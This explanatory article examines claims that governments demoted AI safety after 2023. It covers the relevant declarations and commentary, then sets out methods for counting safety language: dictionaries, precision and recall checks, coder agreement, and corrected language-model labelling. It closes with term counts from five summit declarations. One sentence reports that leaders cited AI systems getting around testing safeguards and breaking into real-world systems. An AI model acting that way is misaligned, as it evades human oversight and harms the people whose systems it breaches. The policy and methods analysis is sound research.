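# Measuring the demotion of safety language in government AI documents

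## What does it mean to say that governments have demoted AI safety?

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems, including ordinary malfunctions, deliberate misuse and loss of human control. Heads of government took the subject up in November 2023, when Britain hosted an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and governments have since issued many declarations, strategies and speeches about AI. Many commentators see a demotion of safety in these texts, meaning that governments now give it a lower priority. They say that after 2023 leaders stopped talking about danger and began talking about growth.

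Anda Bologa made one of the bluntest versions of the claim in a piece for the Center for European Policy Analysis. She wrote that the words "risk" and "safety" recur in the Bletchley Declaration, while neither appears in the declaration that closed the New Delhi AI Impact Summit in February 2026. She said that the 2023 world in which governments wanted to contain AI "has vanished". Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, had already observed that "safety" does not appear in the Statement on AI for Prosperity that G7 leaders issued in 2025. He found the same shift away from safety at NATO, at the Munich Security Conference and in stalled legislation on both sides of the Atlantic.

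The example usually cited for Britain is the AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025, a set of 50 recommendations for using AI to grow the economy, written by Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who advises the government. In *Shifting the UK’s AI Focus*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Natasha Buckley and Pia Hüsch used the heading "Priority Shift Away from Safety and Security" to sum up their view. But they conceded that the plan abolished none of Britain's safety work and confirmed the importance of the AI Safety Institute, the public body that tests advanced models. The lighter emphasis on safety is not in dispute, since the government itself pointed it out, as Debbie Heywood noted in her coverage of the plan for the law firm Taylor Wessing.

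Campaigners cite the names of the AI summits as evidence that governments have demoted safety. *AI Summits Need to Take Safety Seriously Again*, a petition for Canada's delegation to speak up in New Delhi, traces a shift from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact". In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Jess Whittlestone also gives the change from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" as her best illustration. But the names are weak evidence, because the host chooses the name and the hosts were Britain, France and India. The names could have changed in this way without any government changing its mind.

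Whittlestone wrote that policymakers' interest has "waxed and waned", so it could rise again. Fortune (2025), covering the White House's AI Action Plan that July, thought that researchers worried about existential risk would have a hard time, and guessed that a comeback would require something to go wrong and the public to push back. The first of these now seems to have happened. When a group of national leaders called for control of the most capable models in September 2026, they cited AI systems that had got around testing safeguards and broken into real-world systems.

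A dissenting reading predates that return. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) is a commentary by people who attended the New Delhi summit, and one of its headings is "AI safety abides". The commentary accepts that safety had stopped being the organising frame of the summits, but disputes that the work had stopped. US federal guidance of April 2025 still told agencies to prefer AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient"; the American institute, under a new name, still convened an international network of its counterparts; and Yoshua Bengio presented the latest International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science on AI risks, in New Delhi. Both readings could be right, because Bologa's evidence is mostly about words and the commentary's is mostly about what agencies and experts went on doing.

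### The documents in order

In November 2023 governments issued a declaration at Bletchley Park, and in the same year the G7 produced a code of conduct for AI developers through its Hiroshima AI Process. At the Seoul summit of 2024, AI companies made the Frontier Safety Commitments. On 13 January 2025 Britain published Clifford's plan, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), and the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* response. The prime minister launched the plan in a speech, Starmer's *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). The AI Action Summit in Paris closed on 11 February 2025 with the Paris statement, which the French presidency issued as Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign it. The G7 leaders issued their Statement on AI for Prosperity at their 2025 summit in Alberta,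 and the White House published its AI Action Plan that July. Governments at the New Delhi summit issued their declaration on 21 February 2026, according to AFP's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), where "frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Twenty-two leaders had endorsed it when the Hindustan Times published *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. The Paris Call, a separate document from the 2025 Paris statement, was published on 9 November 2026 as Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, lists its signatories as ten AI companies and six countries: France, Canada, Finland,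 Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain.

### Four claims under one word

"Governments have demoted AI safety" can mean that they use fewer safety words, give safety a smaller share of their attention, spend less money and employ fewer people on it, or take less legal action. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

If the claim is about wording, the natural measure is the term rate, the number of times a term occurs per 1,000 words of text. A fall in that rate across several documents of the same kind from the same government, such as successive national strategies, would confirm the claim, while a steady or rising rate would refute it. Kraus compared G7 texts with earlier G7 texts, which is close to a like-for-like comparison. Bologa compared a text from a British summit with one from an Indian summit. Dozens of governments negotiate such texts, so a change between the two does not show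 which governments changed their positions.

The size of the decline also depends on the starting year. Kraus described the G7's record as a full circle, in which its documents from 2016 to 2018 dwelt mostly on the benefits of AI, caution grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and the caution then receded. An analyst who starts in 2023 starts near the peak of that caution, and would probably find a much smaller fall by starting in 2017.

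Attention, which analysts call salience, is the share of an agenda's sessions, an advisory body's seats or a speech's paragraphs that goes to safety. A member of Canada's AI strategy task force noted in the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) that only four of its thirty members, or 13 per cent, focused on safety. This is a low share, but showing a fall would require the same figure for an earlier Canadian body with a similar job. If safety specialists held four of thirty seats there too, the claim of demotion would fail for Canada.

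The amount of safety discussion can also grow while its share shrinks. Bletchley was a closed event about risk, while New Delhi drew 300,000 people and was, according to the Brookings commentary, "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". Civil-society groups still ran discussions there on safety, governance and evaluation. More people may well have discussed AI safety in New Delhi than at Bletchley, with safety taking up a far smaller part of the event.

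Money and staff are easier to define, but the figures are harder to find. The claim holds if actual spending, adjusted for inflation, and staff numbers fall from year to year at the bodies that do the safety work, and fails if they stay the same or rise. Funding announcements make poor baselines because a launch figure is not an annual budget. For example, Kraus reported that in 2023 Britain announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, but comparing that figure with a later year's budget would not show whether funding had fallen.

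Safety can also gain funding while losing rank among a government's priorities. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced €50 billion of public funding for AI infrastructure, according to DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). If a government doubled its safety budget in a year when it multiplied its infrastructure budget by ten, one person could correctly say that safety had been demoted and another that it was still funded. They could keep arguing for years if neither said whether they meant rank or money.

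Legal action covers statutes, binding rules and their enforcement. Withdrawn bills, repealed orders and postponed duties would confirm a demotion, while new binding duties that reduce harm would count against it once in force. The 2025 record that Kraus assembled mostly indicates demotion. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability, and the US Congress considered blocking most state AI laws without passing federal ones to replace them. But California legislators had passed 18 new AI laws, and Texas had its own Responsible AI Governance Act, so the answer for the United States depends on whether the analyst looks at federal or state law. Not every AI statute counts as a safety measure, either. Some commentators praised South Korea's as far friendlier to innovation than the EU's AI Act.

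Safety terms can become less frequent in a government's documents while its spending on safety rises. In a made-up case, a ministry publishes a strategy of 10,000 words in which safety terms occur 60 times, a rate of 6 per 1,000. Two years later it publishes one of 20,000 words, again with 60 safety terms, so the rate halves to 3 per 1,000. Meanwhile, it raises its safety institute's budget from £50 million to £60 million, and prices rise by 5 per cent. A commentator who compared only the two strategies would report a demotion, even though the institute's budget had risen by about 14 per cent in real terms.

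In Britain, for example, the Conservative government that hosted the Bletchley summit and founded the institute had decided, according to Heywood, not to legislate on AI. Labour promised legislation in the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's bills, but the plan it published in January 2025 said much less about safety than the Conservatives had in 2023. At that point the institute was still intact, and a safety law was more likely than it had been under the Conservatives. That prospect then faded. Heywood was expecting a consultation in the spring, but in August Kraus wrote that Britain was still putting off legislation.

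The Paris Call puts safety back in the title of an international declaration, and the companies that signed it promised outside testing and ways of shutting their models down. But the law has not changed to match. Stanciuc reported that there are no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacks means of enforcement.

### Safety from what?

All four measures depend on which harms count as safety issues, and people who work on AI disagree about that. Some use the word to mean catastrophe, such as a frontier model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Others mean the harm AI systems already do to ordinary people through bias, faulty decisions or fraud. For a third group, safety overlaps with national security. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, raised the first two concerns during the Bletchley summit. In a passage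 quoted by the AI Now Institute, she called existential threats "profound" and then turned to threats "currently causing harm". The people interviewed for IAPP's *The outlook for AI safety regulation in the US* complained that people debating regulation sometimes overlook how much the word "safety" can cover.

In the United States the ambiguity has become partisan. Kraus reports that some Republicans suspect that people who talk about AI safety are often promoting a left-wing social agenda under another name. Senator Ted Cruz accused one AI policy nonprofit of promoting "so-called 'safety' standards" that matched "Biden-era censorship". The White House recommended in its AI Action Plan that misinformation, diversity and climate change be removed from the government's main guide to managing AI risk. An analyst who counts those subjects as safety would record this change as a demotion, while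 one who counts only catastrophic risk would not. The same applies to the British institute's announcement in 2025, when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

Advocates adapt their language to the government in power, which makes the record even harder to interpret. After Donald Trump returned to office, several American safety groups described their aims in terms his administration already favored. Varun Krovi of the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund told Tech Brew (2025) that export controls on chips and federal support for domestic chip production would make AI safer. If chip policy counts as safety policy, the United States did a great deal for safety in the same period that its vice president told a Paris audience he had not come to talk about AI safety.

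Commentators can read the same document or decision in opposite ways. The petitioners who wrote to Canada's delegation quote Max Tegmark of MIT, who called the omission of safety from the Paris statement "a recipe for disaster". Mark Scott, in the DFRLab analysis, wrote on the day the summit closed that safety was "baked into" the statement. They were probably thinking of different harms. Britain's refusal to sign the statement has also been read in different ways. Kraus lists it among the signs of a retreat from safety. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, point out that Britain had complained that the statement contained too little on national security and practical governance, and suggest Britain may have been defending the legacy of Bletchley.

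The Paris Call brings back safety language more for catastrophic and national-security harms than for other kinds. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the signatories want evaluations to look especially at malicious use in cyberattacks, at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and at loss of control. An analyst interested in bias in hiring software would gain little from this. The English title has "safety and security", while Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) uses the single word *sécurité* for both, so nobody could tell from the French title alone whether safety had come back or security had replaced it.

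## How do you count safety language reliably?

A word count is the easiest way to test the claim that governments use fewer safety words than they did in 2023, because anyone can repeat it. It is also easy to skew, because the analyst chooses which documents and words to count and which parts of the page to leave out, and each choice can change the result. The analyst should therefore make these choices in writing before counting anything, starting with the documents.

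### Choosing documents and fixing their text

A selection rule is usable if a stranger could apply it and get the same list. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) defines a national AI strategy as a document strictly about AI that covers a whole country. This definition excluded Canada's AI strategies for its civil service and its armed forces, though both have "AI strategy" in their titles. Faveri and Bhasin identified 95 countries with a strategy and ended up with 74 documents, after dropping texts that were not public or not in English and counting each updated strategy separately.

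The documents should also be of the same kind, as the G7 texts that Kraus compared nearly were, and researchers should not select them by the word they intend to count. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) studied how the AI company OpenAI writes about ethics and safety. They included all 424 articles they could find on its website, but only those research publications that contained some form of the word "ethic". That suited their close reading of how the company used the word, but an average taken from those publications alone would have greatly overstated how often it appears. They therefore also went back to all 180 publications they had reviewed and reported that 31 of them, or 17.2 per cent, contained it. Collecting government texts by searching for "AI safety" would likewise overstate how often governments mention it.

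Next the analyst saves a copy of each text and records the date and language version, because institutions edit their web pages. Wilfley and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had first filed a 2023 post under "Safety & Alignment" and later under "Safety" alone, so a count of "alignment" on that page would depend on the year it was made. Extracting text from PDFs also introduces errors. For *AI Governance in the GCC States*, a study of six Gulf countries' strategies, Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025) needed character-recognition software for about 17 per cent of their text and put its error rate below 5 per cent. They also had the Arabic documents translated, which is another source of error. Duplicates matter in large collections, and ministries republish one another's press releases. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, retrieved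 15,539 news articles and removed 4,827 as complete or near-complete copies.

Headers, footnotes and signatory lists can distort the count. A running header that repeats the title "AI safety and security" adds two hits on every page. Footnotes cite earlier documents by name, so a text can mention the "AI Safety Summit" ten times without discussing safety. Signatory lists lower the rate by adding words. Suppose a declaration has 600 words and 6 safety terms, a rate of 10 per 1,000. Adding 200 words of country names lowers the rate to 7.5, so a declaration from a better-attended summit can appear to demote safety language.

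Wilfley and colleagues dropped footnotes, references and acknowledgements. Loughran and McDonald (2011), in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*, had a similar problem with the annual reports that American companies file with their regulator. Most include a standard certificate, signed by the chief executive, with words such as "untrue", "omit" and "fraud" that provide no information about the particular company. Loughran and McDonald left such exhibits out, then checked that their main conclusions still held with the exhibits included. For AI documents, a sensible default is to count the body text and headings, leave out the title, running headers, footnotes and signatories, and then recount with everything included. If the two counts differ, readers should see both.

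Names of institutions should be counted separately, because renaming an institution can change the count even when the rest of the text stays the same. After Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, mentions of the body by its new name no longer added to the count of "safety".

### Building two dictionaries

A dictionary, in this kind of work, is the fixed list of words and phrases that the analyst counts as signs of a subject. A dictionary borrowed from another field can miscount. For years, finance researchers measured the negative tone of company reports with a list of negative words that Harvard researchers had drawn up for psychology and sociology. Loughran and McDonald tested the list on 50,115 annual reports filed between 1994 and 2008 and found that 73.8 per cent of the "negative" words it picked up were not negative in a financial context. These included "tax", "cost", "capital",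 "board", "liability" and "vice", often in phrases such as "board of directors" or "vice-president".

Misclassified words that appear in nearly every company's report, such as "liability", add noise, which tends to hide real relationships. Words like "mine" and "cancer" are worse because they cluster in the reports of mining and drug companies, so an analyst trying to measure negative tone partly measures industry. Loughran and McDonald drew up a list of 2,337 negative words based on how companies actually wrote. Sorting firms by the Harvard list had shown no pattern in share returns around the filing date, while sorting them by the new list showed a strong one.

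A loose safety dictionary will count phrases such as "securing investment", "risk capital" and "energy security" in a growth strategy, even though they aren't about AI safety. These phrases become more common as a government turns towards growth, so the error would rise as real safety language fell.

One option is to search for longer phrases, which produce fewer false hits but miss more genuine ones. *Brainrot* (2026) counted safety subjects in thousands of academic papers, too many to check the hits by hand, so it replaced "child" with "child abuse" and "child harassment". An analyst with only a few dozen government documents can instead use a broad dictionary and check the hits thoroughly afterwards. She should collect candidate terms from both the earliest and the latest documents, because a dictionary drawn only from 2023 texts would measure how far governments still write as they did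 in 2023.

Words also change meaning while the dictionary stays the same. *The Effects of Sentiment Evolution in Financial Texts* reports that even Loughran and McDonald's negative words became less negative over time in annual reports. The University of Notre Dame's *Loughran-McDonald Master Dictionary w/ Sentiment Word Lists* records the year in which the editors removed a word from a category, a good practice for anyone who expects to update a list. In OpenAI's articles, "policy" occurs 143 times in 2017, 10 times in 2020 and 122 times in 2024. The 2017 peak probably has little to do with government, since in reinforcement learning a "policy" is the rule a program uses to pick its next action.

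The analyst also needs a growth dictionary, with terms such as "productivity", "competitiveness" and "investment", built from the same documents and checked just as strictly. Without it, a falling safety rate is hard to interpret. If growth terms fall in proportion, the newer document may just cover more subjects, such as schools or energy. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), an analysis of company annual reports, found that the share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8 to 4.8 per cent between 2020 and 2022. That rise alone would suggest growing concern, but the share mentioning that the company was adopting AI rose from 13.8 to 22.5 per cent, so the gap widened.

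The hardest decision is whether to include "security" in the list of safety terms. When a government replaces "safety" with "security", a count that includes both words makes it seem not to have changed, while a count that leaves out "security" makes it seem to have abandoned the subject. Publishing both counts is better than defending one.

### Counting

The term rate is

$$r = 1000 \times \frac{c}{n}$$

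where $c$ is the number of times that dictionary terms occur in the text and $n$ is the number of words in the text. The analyst has to decide in advance whether "AI safety risks" is one hit or two, and then stick to it.

Word counts need to be divided by the length of the text, a step people often leave out. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared the speeches of Democratic and Republican senators on abortion and showed that, by raw counts, the most Republican words were "the", "of" and "and", because Republicans had talked more. Wilfley and colleagues report raw yearly totals, in which "safe" and its variants rose from 384 in 2023 to 687 in 2024. Some of that rise may have come from the company publishing more. In the *AI Risk Observatory*, the number of annual reports mentioning AI risk rose about 23-fold between 2020 and 2025, but their share of all reports rose only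 about 15-fold, because the collection had grown.

In short texts, small edits can change the rate noticeably. In a 700-word declaration, one additional "safety", which could come from a changed heading, raises the rate by 1.4 per 1,000 words. Reports on summit declarations should therefore always give the raw count and the length beside the rate.

### Checking the hits by hand

Two numbers describe how well a dictionary works. Precision is the share of hits that are really about the subject, and recall is the share of passages about the subject that the dictionary catches:

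$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ (true positives) is the number of hits that are about AI safety, $FP$ (false positives) the number that are not, and $FN$ (false negatives) the number of safety passages with no hit. To estimate precision, the analyst reads a random sample of hits. Estimating recall takes more work, because she has to read a random sample of whole paragraphs to find safety passages with no hit. If each hit corresponds to one passage, $r \times P / R$ estimates the true rate.

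In this invented example, a ministry publishes AI strategies in 2023 and 2025. The dictionary finds 120 hits in the first and 175 in the second, which is longer. The rate rises from 6 to 7 per 1,000 words, which suggests that the ministry talks about safety more than it used to. The analyst then reads 50 random hits from each strategy. In the 2023 text, 45 concern harm from AI. In the 2025 text, only 25 do, and the rest are phrases such as "secure investment" and "energy security".

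| Invented figures | 2023 strategy | 2025 strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Hits | 120 | 175 |
| Rate per 1,000 words | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Precision, from 50 hits each | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Rate after correcting for precision | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Recall, from paragraphs read in full | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Rate after correcting for both | 6.0 | 5.8 |

Checking the hits turned a 17 per cent rise into a 35 per cent fall. Fifty hits is a small sample, so the precision in 2025 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. Even so, the corrected 2025 rate would be between about 2.5 and 4.5, below the 2023 range of roughly 4.9 to 5.9.

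In this example, the fall almost disappears once recall is taken into account, because by 2025 the ministry had started writing "assurance" and "guardrails", which were not in the dictionary. Most analysts would wrongly report a demotion because they skip the recall check, which is tedious. The check matters most when officials have swapped one vocabulary for another.

The check depends on people agreeing about what counts. Vice President J. D. Vance's remark in Paris, that he had not come to talk about AI safety, is a hit and is undeniably about the subject. Whether it counts as safety language is a matter for the coding rules. Two people should code the same passages separately, and Krippendorff's alpha measures how far they agree beyond what chance would produce:

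$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ the disagreement to expect if the same labels had fallen on passages at random. With two coders and a yes-or-no question, $D_o$ is the share of passages on which they differ, and

$$D_e = \frac{2\,n_1 n_0}{N(N-1)}$$

where $n_1$ is the number of "yes" labels the two coders gave between them, $n_0$ the number of "no" labels, and $N$ the total. Suppose that they code 100 passages and differ on 10, and that 120 of their 200 labels are "yes". Then $D_o$ is 0.10, $D_e$ is about 0.48 and alpha is about 0.79. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, suggested 0.80 as the level for firm conclusions and 0.667 as the lowest level for tentative ones.

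Percentage agreement can be badly misleading when the subject is rare. If two coders disagree on 10 passages out of 100 and both say "no" to the rest, they agree 90 per cent of the time but never agree that a passage is about safety. Alpha is then about −0.05. Albous and colleagues used a related measure, Cohen's kappa, and got 0.78 over their whole set of documents, then settled the remaining disagreements by discussion.

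### Finding the words that changed

A dictionary can only count the words the analyst thought to include. To find others, she can look for the words that most distinguish the older texts from the newer ones. Monroe and colleagues showed why each of the obvious ways to do this goes wrong. Differences in rates favour very common words, whose rates vary a lot simply because they are used so often. Ratios favour rare words. In the Senate speeches they studied, the odds of a Republican using a variant of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense, but the figure for "April" was 7.4. Deleting common words such as "the" and "her" beforehand doesn't solve the problem, because "her" is a political word in a debate about abortion.

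Their solution compares the odds of each word in two sets of texts after adding some imaginary prior text to both, and then divides by the uncertainty:

$$\delta_w = \log\frac{y^{A}_w + a_w}{n^{A} + a_0 - y^{A}_w - a_w} \;-\; \log\frac{y^{B}_w + a_w}{n^{B} + a_0 - y^{B}_w - a_w}$$

$$\sigma^2_w \approx \frac{1}{y^{A}_w + a_w} + \frac{1}{y^{B}_w + a_w} \qquad z_w = \frac{\delta_w}{\sigma_w}$$

$A$ and $B$ are the two sets of texts. $y^A_w$ is the number of times word $w$ occurs in set $A$, and $n^A$ is the total number of words in that set. $a_w$ is the number of imaginary occurrences of $w$, and $a_0$ is the sum of these over all words. Together, the $a_w$ values form the Dirichlet prior, named after a probability distribution over sets of proportions. The analyst sets them in proportion to how common each word is in a large body of similar writing, so the starting assumption is that both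 sets use ordinary language, and only real evidence shifts the estimates away from it. $\delta_w$ is the log-odds ratio, which is positive when the word is more typical of $A$. Monroe and colleagues marked words whose $z_w$ was above 1.96 or below −1.96.

Suppose an older strategy of 10,000 words and a newer one of 20,000 each contain "safety" 60 times, and only the older one mentions "Bletchley", twice. We add 1,000 imaginary words to each document's counts, including 4 for "safety" and 0.1 for "Bletchley". The log-odds ratio is then 3.7 for "Bletchley" and only 0.65 for "safety", so a ranking by ratio would put "Bletchley" first. But the ratio for "Bletchley" is much less certain because the word occurs only twice, so its $z$ score is 1.1, compared with 3.7 for "safety".

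The scores still somewhat overstate the evidence, because the formula treats each word as an independent draw. In practice, a paragraph about safety may use "safety" five times and the next paragraph not at all. The method is best for discovering vocabulary, such as the invented ministry's "assurance" and "guardrails". The analyst should then test those words on other documents, since they will necessarily distinguish the texts she found them in.

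Analysts often reach for another score, TF-IDF, because most text-analysis software provides it. The name stands for "term frequency–inverse document frequency", and a common version is

$$\text{tf-idf}_{w,d} = f_{w,d} \times \ln\frac{N}{d_w}$$

where $f_{w,d}$ is the frequency of word $w$ in document $d$, $N$ the number of documents and $d_w$ the number that contain $w$. Engineers use it for search. Someone looking for documents about pandemics is helped by a rare word like "vaccine" and not by "government", which is in all of them. A word found in every document gets $\ln 1$, which is zero.

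TF-IDF is unsuitable for measuring change because a word's score depends on how many of the documents contain it, and a word found in all of them scores zero. Among the ethical principles in the six Gulf strategies, privacy appears in all six and scores 0.00, while "benefit to humanity" appears only in Qatar's and scores 1.79. Albous and colleagues correctly read the scores as showing which principles were widely shared and which were unusual, but a hurried reader could easily take privacy for the least important. If five successive declarations all contained the word "safety", 40 times in the first and once in the last, it would score zero in every one. If the fifth dropped the word, its score in the other four would rise above zero, so the figure for a 2023 text would change because of something governments did in 2026.

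Loughran and McDonald found that giving very common words less weight largely fixed the Harvard word list, which then gave results similar to those from their own list. They were comparing companies, so they wanted words that nearly every company uses to matter less. But an analyst of demotion wants to know how often governments use a word, even if nearly all of them use it.

### Alternatives to a dictionary

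The oldest alternative is to read every sentence and assign it to a category. This is slow and needs a written codebook and at least two coders, but it is still the most trustworthy method for small collections, and there is no good reason to use another for a dozen summit declarations. With hundreds of long documents it becomes too expensive, and coders who work for months tend to change how they apply the rules.

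Scaling methods place whole documents along a line. In Wordscores, the analyst picks reference texts and assigns them positions, say +1 for a text that is all about safety and −1 for one that is all about growth. The program scores each word by how much more often it occurs in one reference than the other, then scores new texts by the words they contain. The results depend heavily on the reference texts and pick up every difference between them. If the safety reference is a declaration and the growth reference is a plan, any later declaration may score as pro-safety because it is worded like a declaration. Monroe and colleagues also showed that, with two sets of texts, the weights Wordscores uses are almost identical to simple differences in rates, so they also overvalue common words.

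Wordfish, which Jonathan Slapin and Sven-Oliver Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It estimates document positions and word weights together from word counts alone, assuming that a single dimension explains most of the variation. The analyst then has to work out what that dimension is. In AI documents it could be safety against growth, or diplomatic prose against management prose. Monroe and colleagues noted that the word that best marked the German left in Slapin and Proksch's results was "pornographie", but thought this was probably a matter of interpretation, since the method allows for the uncertainty of rare words when it places documents.

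A topic model groups words that tend to occur together, and the analyst reads the groups and names them. It needs many documents, so five declarations are far too few. It may also fail to produce a separate group for safety. Tjondronegoro (2024), in *Strategic AI Governance*, used a related kind of software to map the concepts in 14 national strategies published between 2017 and 2021. The main themes were AI, data, technology and government, with data at the centre. Safety was not among them, even though India's strategy, for example, includes a call for safe and reliable deployment.

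Ryazanov and colleagues used a method partway between counting words and reading texts. They ran 49,120 sentences about AI from news articles through a program that identifies the kind of situation a sentence describes, such as a warning, and who plays which part in it. Two people then coded samples of 200 sentences by hand. The study found that AI had become more closely associated with danger in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The method can distinguish a minister who warns about AI from one who warns about regulating it, and a dictionary-based word count cannot do this. However, it misses sentences that refer to AI only as "it", and the researchers caution that a change in language may not correspond exactly to a change in discourse.

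Since about 2023, the popular method has been to ask a large language model whether each paragraph concerns safety. These models are often accurate, but their remaining errors can still make the results unreliable. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) simulated a study with labels that were 90 per cent accurate, and its 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the right answer only 40 per cent of the time. Labelling errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to whatever the analyst is comparing. A study of demotion compares years, and a model that misreads "security" will make more mistakes in 2025 than in 2023.

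The correction that Egami and colleagues propose requires people to code a random sample of the paragraphs. For each paragraph $i$ it replaces the model's label with

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat g_i)$$

where $\hat g_i$ is the machine's prediction, $Y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded that paragraph and 0 if not, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that it fell into the sample. In the full method $\hat g_i$ comes from a second model that learns from the hand-coded paragraphs, but the language model's own label will do for an illustration. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the model marks 200 of 1,000 paragraphs as being about safety. A person codes 100 at random, so $\pi$ is 0.1, and finds that the model wrongly marked 8 of them and missed 3. The model overcounted by 5 in the sample, and each sampled paragraph stands for ten, so the estimate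 drops from 200 to 150. The margin of error is about six percentage points either way, which means that the estimate of 15 per cent is not clearly different from the original 20. Narrowing it takes more hand-coding or a better model.

The method stays valid even if the language model is terrible, though the confidence intervals will be wide. Every paragraph must have a known, nonzero probability of being sampled for human coding, so an analyst who has coded a sample of the 2023 to 2025 documents must also sample from a declaration published in 2026 before applying the correction to it. The number of human labels can be modest. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023) reports that, with only 25 labels, the corrected 95 per cent intervals had more than 86 per cent coverage on all 17 of its classification tasks, which is still short of the intended 95 per cent.

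*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compares several ways of combining human and machine labels. Overwriting the machine's labels wherever a human label exists leaves the errors in all the other paragraphs, while corrected estimators use the human sample to adjust the overall estimate. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) covers the case where the human labels are unreliable too, which will be common here because people disagree about whether bias or misinformation counts as a safety issue. Researchers can also skew the findings by trying ten prompts and reporting the one that gave the most interesting result. As with dictionaries, the remedy is to settle on the prompt and the model version before looking at the comparison.

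### What studies of AI strategies have counted

Most of the published work on government AI documents records whether a subject is present. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of reports by US state committees on AI, matched each risk to a standard catalogue and counted any mention "regardless of detail or emphasis". Albous and colleagues noted which principles each Gulf strategy included, and found "robustness and safety" in three of the six. Present-or-absent coding is quick to check and works across languages. But it gives the same score to a strategy with a chapter on safety and one with a single sentence, so it would show no change if a government moved from one to the other.

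Faveri and Bhasin have the largest collection, with 74 strategies. They copied out the passage supporting each code so that others can check it, then reduced every code to 1 or 0. Support for research appears in 71 strategies and ethical use of AI in 68, while human rights is a goal in 23 and national security in 15. They treat the national security figure with caution because countries may cover security in separate defence documents, and the same could be true of safety.

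Their results over time are harder to use. They plotted how many strategies contained each code in each year, but 18 of the strategies date from 2019 and only 3 from 2017, so almost every code seems to peak in 2019. They acknowledged this and decided against percentages, because with three documents in a year a code can jump from 0 to 100 per cent. Comparing successive strategies from the same government would avoid the problem, but few governments have published enough of them to make a series.

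Faveri and Bhasin also write that the newer strategies give greater weight to AI safety frameworks, alongside computing power, data and talent. Commentators on the demotion of safety language say roughly the opposite. Faveri and Bhasin did not code for safety frameworks, and suggest that future researchers should. None of these studies calculated how often safety terms occur per 1,000 words in successive documents from the same government.

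## What do word counts show in the summit declarations from 2023 to 2026?

Anda Bologa's CEPA piece correctly states that the New Delhi declaration contains neither "risk" nor "safety". She also argues more broadly that New Delhi completed a gradual shift that began after Bletchley, and testing that requires counts from the other declarations too. There are five to compare, from Bletchley to the Paris Call. All are short and available in English, so one person can count the words by hand in an afternoon.

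The UK government published the official copies of the first two, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) and the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published the Paris statement with a list of its signatories, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the New Delhi text. The counts for the Paris Call come from the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

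### The counts

The count covers body text and headings but not titles or lists of signatories. Plurals and hyphenated words count, so "risk-based" is a hit for "risk", "pro-innovation" for "innovation" and "fail-safe" for "safe". "Cybersecurity" is not a hit for "security" because it is a single word. Each cell gives the number of hits, then the rate per 1,000 words.

| Declaration | Words | "safety" | "safe" | "risk" | "security" | "growth" | "innovation" |
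|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, Nov 2023 | 1,135 | 12 (10.6) | 3 (2.6) | 18 (15.9) | 1 (0.9) | 2 (1.8) | 2 (1.8) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 682 | 8 (11.7) | 4 (5.9) | 4 (5.9) | 0 | 0 | 3 (4.4) |
| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | 797 | 4 (5.0) | 2 (2.5) | 1 (1.3) | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 3 (3.8) |
| New Delhi, Feb 2026 | 916 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 (2.2) | 2 (2.2) | 4 (4.4) |
| Paris Call, Nov 2026 | 877 | 4 (4.6) | 3 (3.4) | 13 (14.8) | 2 (2.3) | 0 | 3 (3.4) |

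"Risk" became rarer at every summit up to New Delhi, then returned almost to its Bletchley rate in the Paris Call. "Safety" held steady from Bletchley to Seoul before it fell, and by November 2026 it had recovered less than half of its Bletchley rate. The size of the recovery an analyst reports therefore depends on which word they count.

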